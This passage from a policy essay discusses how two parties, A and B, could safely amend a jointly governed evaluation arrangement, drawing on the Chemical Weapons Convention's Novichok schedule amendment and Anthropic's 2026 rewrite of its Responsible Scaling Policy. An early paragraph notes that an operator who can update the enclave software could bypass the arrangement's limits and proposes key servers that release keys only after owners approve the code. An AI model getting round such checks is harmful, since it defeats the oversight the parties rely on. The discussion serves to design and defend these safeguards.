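The members can change the constitution itself under its existing rules. If those rules require three of four votes, three members can rewrite them to the fourth's disadvantage. A and B should therefore require a unanimous vote for changes to the voting rules, even if they accept fewer votes for other amendments.

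Control over code is a more serious weakness. Microsoft warns that an operating member who can update the software could install a version that bypasses the constitution's limits. Operators who aren't members can't do this, but they also can't install urgent security repairs. A and B's key servers partly solve this problem. An engineer could install a repair immediately, but the repaired enclave would have a new hash, and neither A's server nor the evaluator's would send it a key until that server's owner had approved the code.

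### The Novichok amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates technical changes from political ones in much the same way, and rivals have tested the procedure. Its *Article XV* makes ordinary amendments very difficult. A third of the member states must support holding a special conference, a single negative vote there defeats the amendment, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

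Changes to the schedules, the treaty's lists of chemicals subject to special controls, follow a simplified procedure:

1. A state submits a proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days to recommend adopting or rejecting the proposal.
3. The recommendation stands if no state objects within another 90 days.
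4. If a state objects, the next conference of all the member states decides.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it.

Article XV also lists provisions that nobody may change this way, including parts of the confidentiality annex and some rules on inspections that one state demands of another. A and B could protect their transcript rules in the same way.

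The schedules didn't change from 1997, when the treaty took effect, until 2020. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the schedules didn't list. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. A second exposure nearby in June killed one person.

Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW at the time, recounts what followed there in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. In April, Guatemala and Russia both raised the possibility of changing the schedules, but the procedure requires a state to submit a formal proposal, and none did until October. Two rival proposals then went through the procedure.

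| Step | US, Canada and the Netherlands | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | 16 October 2018, two families of chemicals | 29 November 2018, five families |
| Executive Council | Recommended adoption, 14 January 2019 | Rejected it, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revision | None | 24 September 2019 |
| Conference | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Adopted, 27 November 2019 |
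| In force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

Both proposals included the chemical used in Salisbury, according to CBW Events, which reports on weapons negotiations. The Council rejected Russia's package largely because OPCW staff judged that one of its five elements didn't meet the criteria for listing. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia called the other proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". Britain's ambassador called the Russian objection a cynical attempt to undermine the OPCW.

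Russia objected 85 days after the Council's decision, near the end of the objection period. Both proposals then went to the conference. Russia revised its proposal to take account of the director-general's evaluation, and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the adopted text. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that no delegation asked to speak, the chair adopted both proposals with a single gavel stroke, and the room applauded.

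States that were accusing each other of murder and lying still amended the list, and it probably helped that each side got its own proposal through. But even the simplified procedure took 600 days from the first proposal to the change taking effect. Without the objections, it would have taken about a year. A and B could shorten every step because they have only a few parties to consult, but an amendment is no substitute for an emergency channel.

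The states had less need than A and B for a retroactive amendment, because the treaty already bans using any toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not the schedules list it. The new entries mainly affected what states have to declare and what inspectors monitor. The general clause discussed earlier could likewise cover cases that A and B's policy does not list.

The new list also soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, two months after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle notes that the OPCW's analysis found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list. A and B should expect a field written in response to one surprise to have similar gaps.

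A and B could borrow the treaty's silence rule for technical changes. As with objections to opening a transcript, they would need proof that the silence was real. Receipts would help, and the treaty requires states to acknowledge receipt of the Council's recommendation within 10 days.

### Anthropic's unilateral rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a unilateral promise, which the company can amend without anyone else's agreement. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

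Anthropic's main stated reason is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

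Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have helped, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The company added that government action had been slow, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security standards alone.

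The company still says it will delay development in two cases. The first is if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it hasn't yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the old pledge would have been hardest to keep.

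Critics object that the pledge was valuable because it was hard to keep. In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that the pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying release is unlikely to cause the same reaction. They fear that other companies will use the rewrite to excuse weakening their own policies, and they note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

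Some people also lost trust in Anthropic's other promises. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its protections if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. Williams and Freund say Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the pledge was binding, and didn't correct it. They came to view the rewrite more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very burdensome measures.

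Under the timing rule, the case for trusting Anthropic's amendment is mixed. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher capability levels, which is when an amendment deserves the most trust. But the company knew far more than outsiders about its coming models, and less than nine months later it declared that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. Outsiders can't tell how much of this the company foresaw in February, and it didn't have to convince any other party that the change was fair.

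The procedure would also have given outsiders little time to object. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can give no advance notice. Under a joint policy, A couldn't remove the emergency menu without convincing B and the evaluator. But a single party that likes a bad rule can also keep it in a joint policy for years, whereas Anthropic can repair one in a single board meeting.

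Joint consent protects the parties only from each other. A and B might both decide that the emergency channel is a nuisance and agree to abolish it. This would breach no contract, but the people running vulnerable servers would be no better off than if one company had abolished it alone. The parties could reduce this risk by giving the government AI institute a veto only over amendments that narrow the channel.
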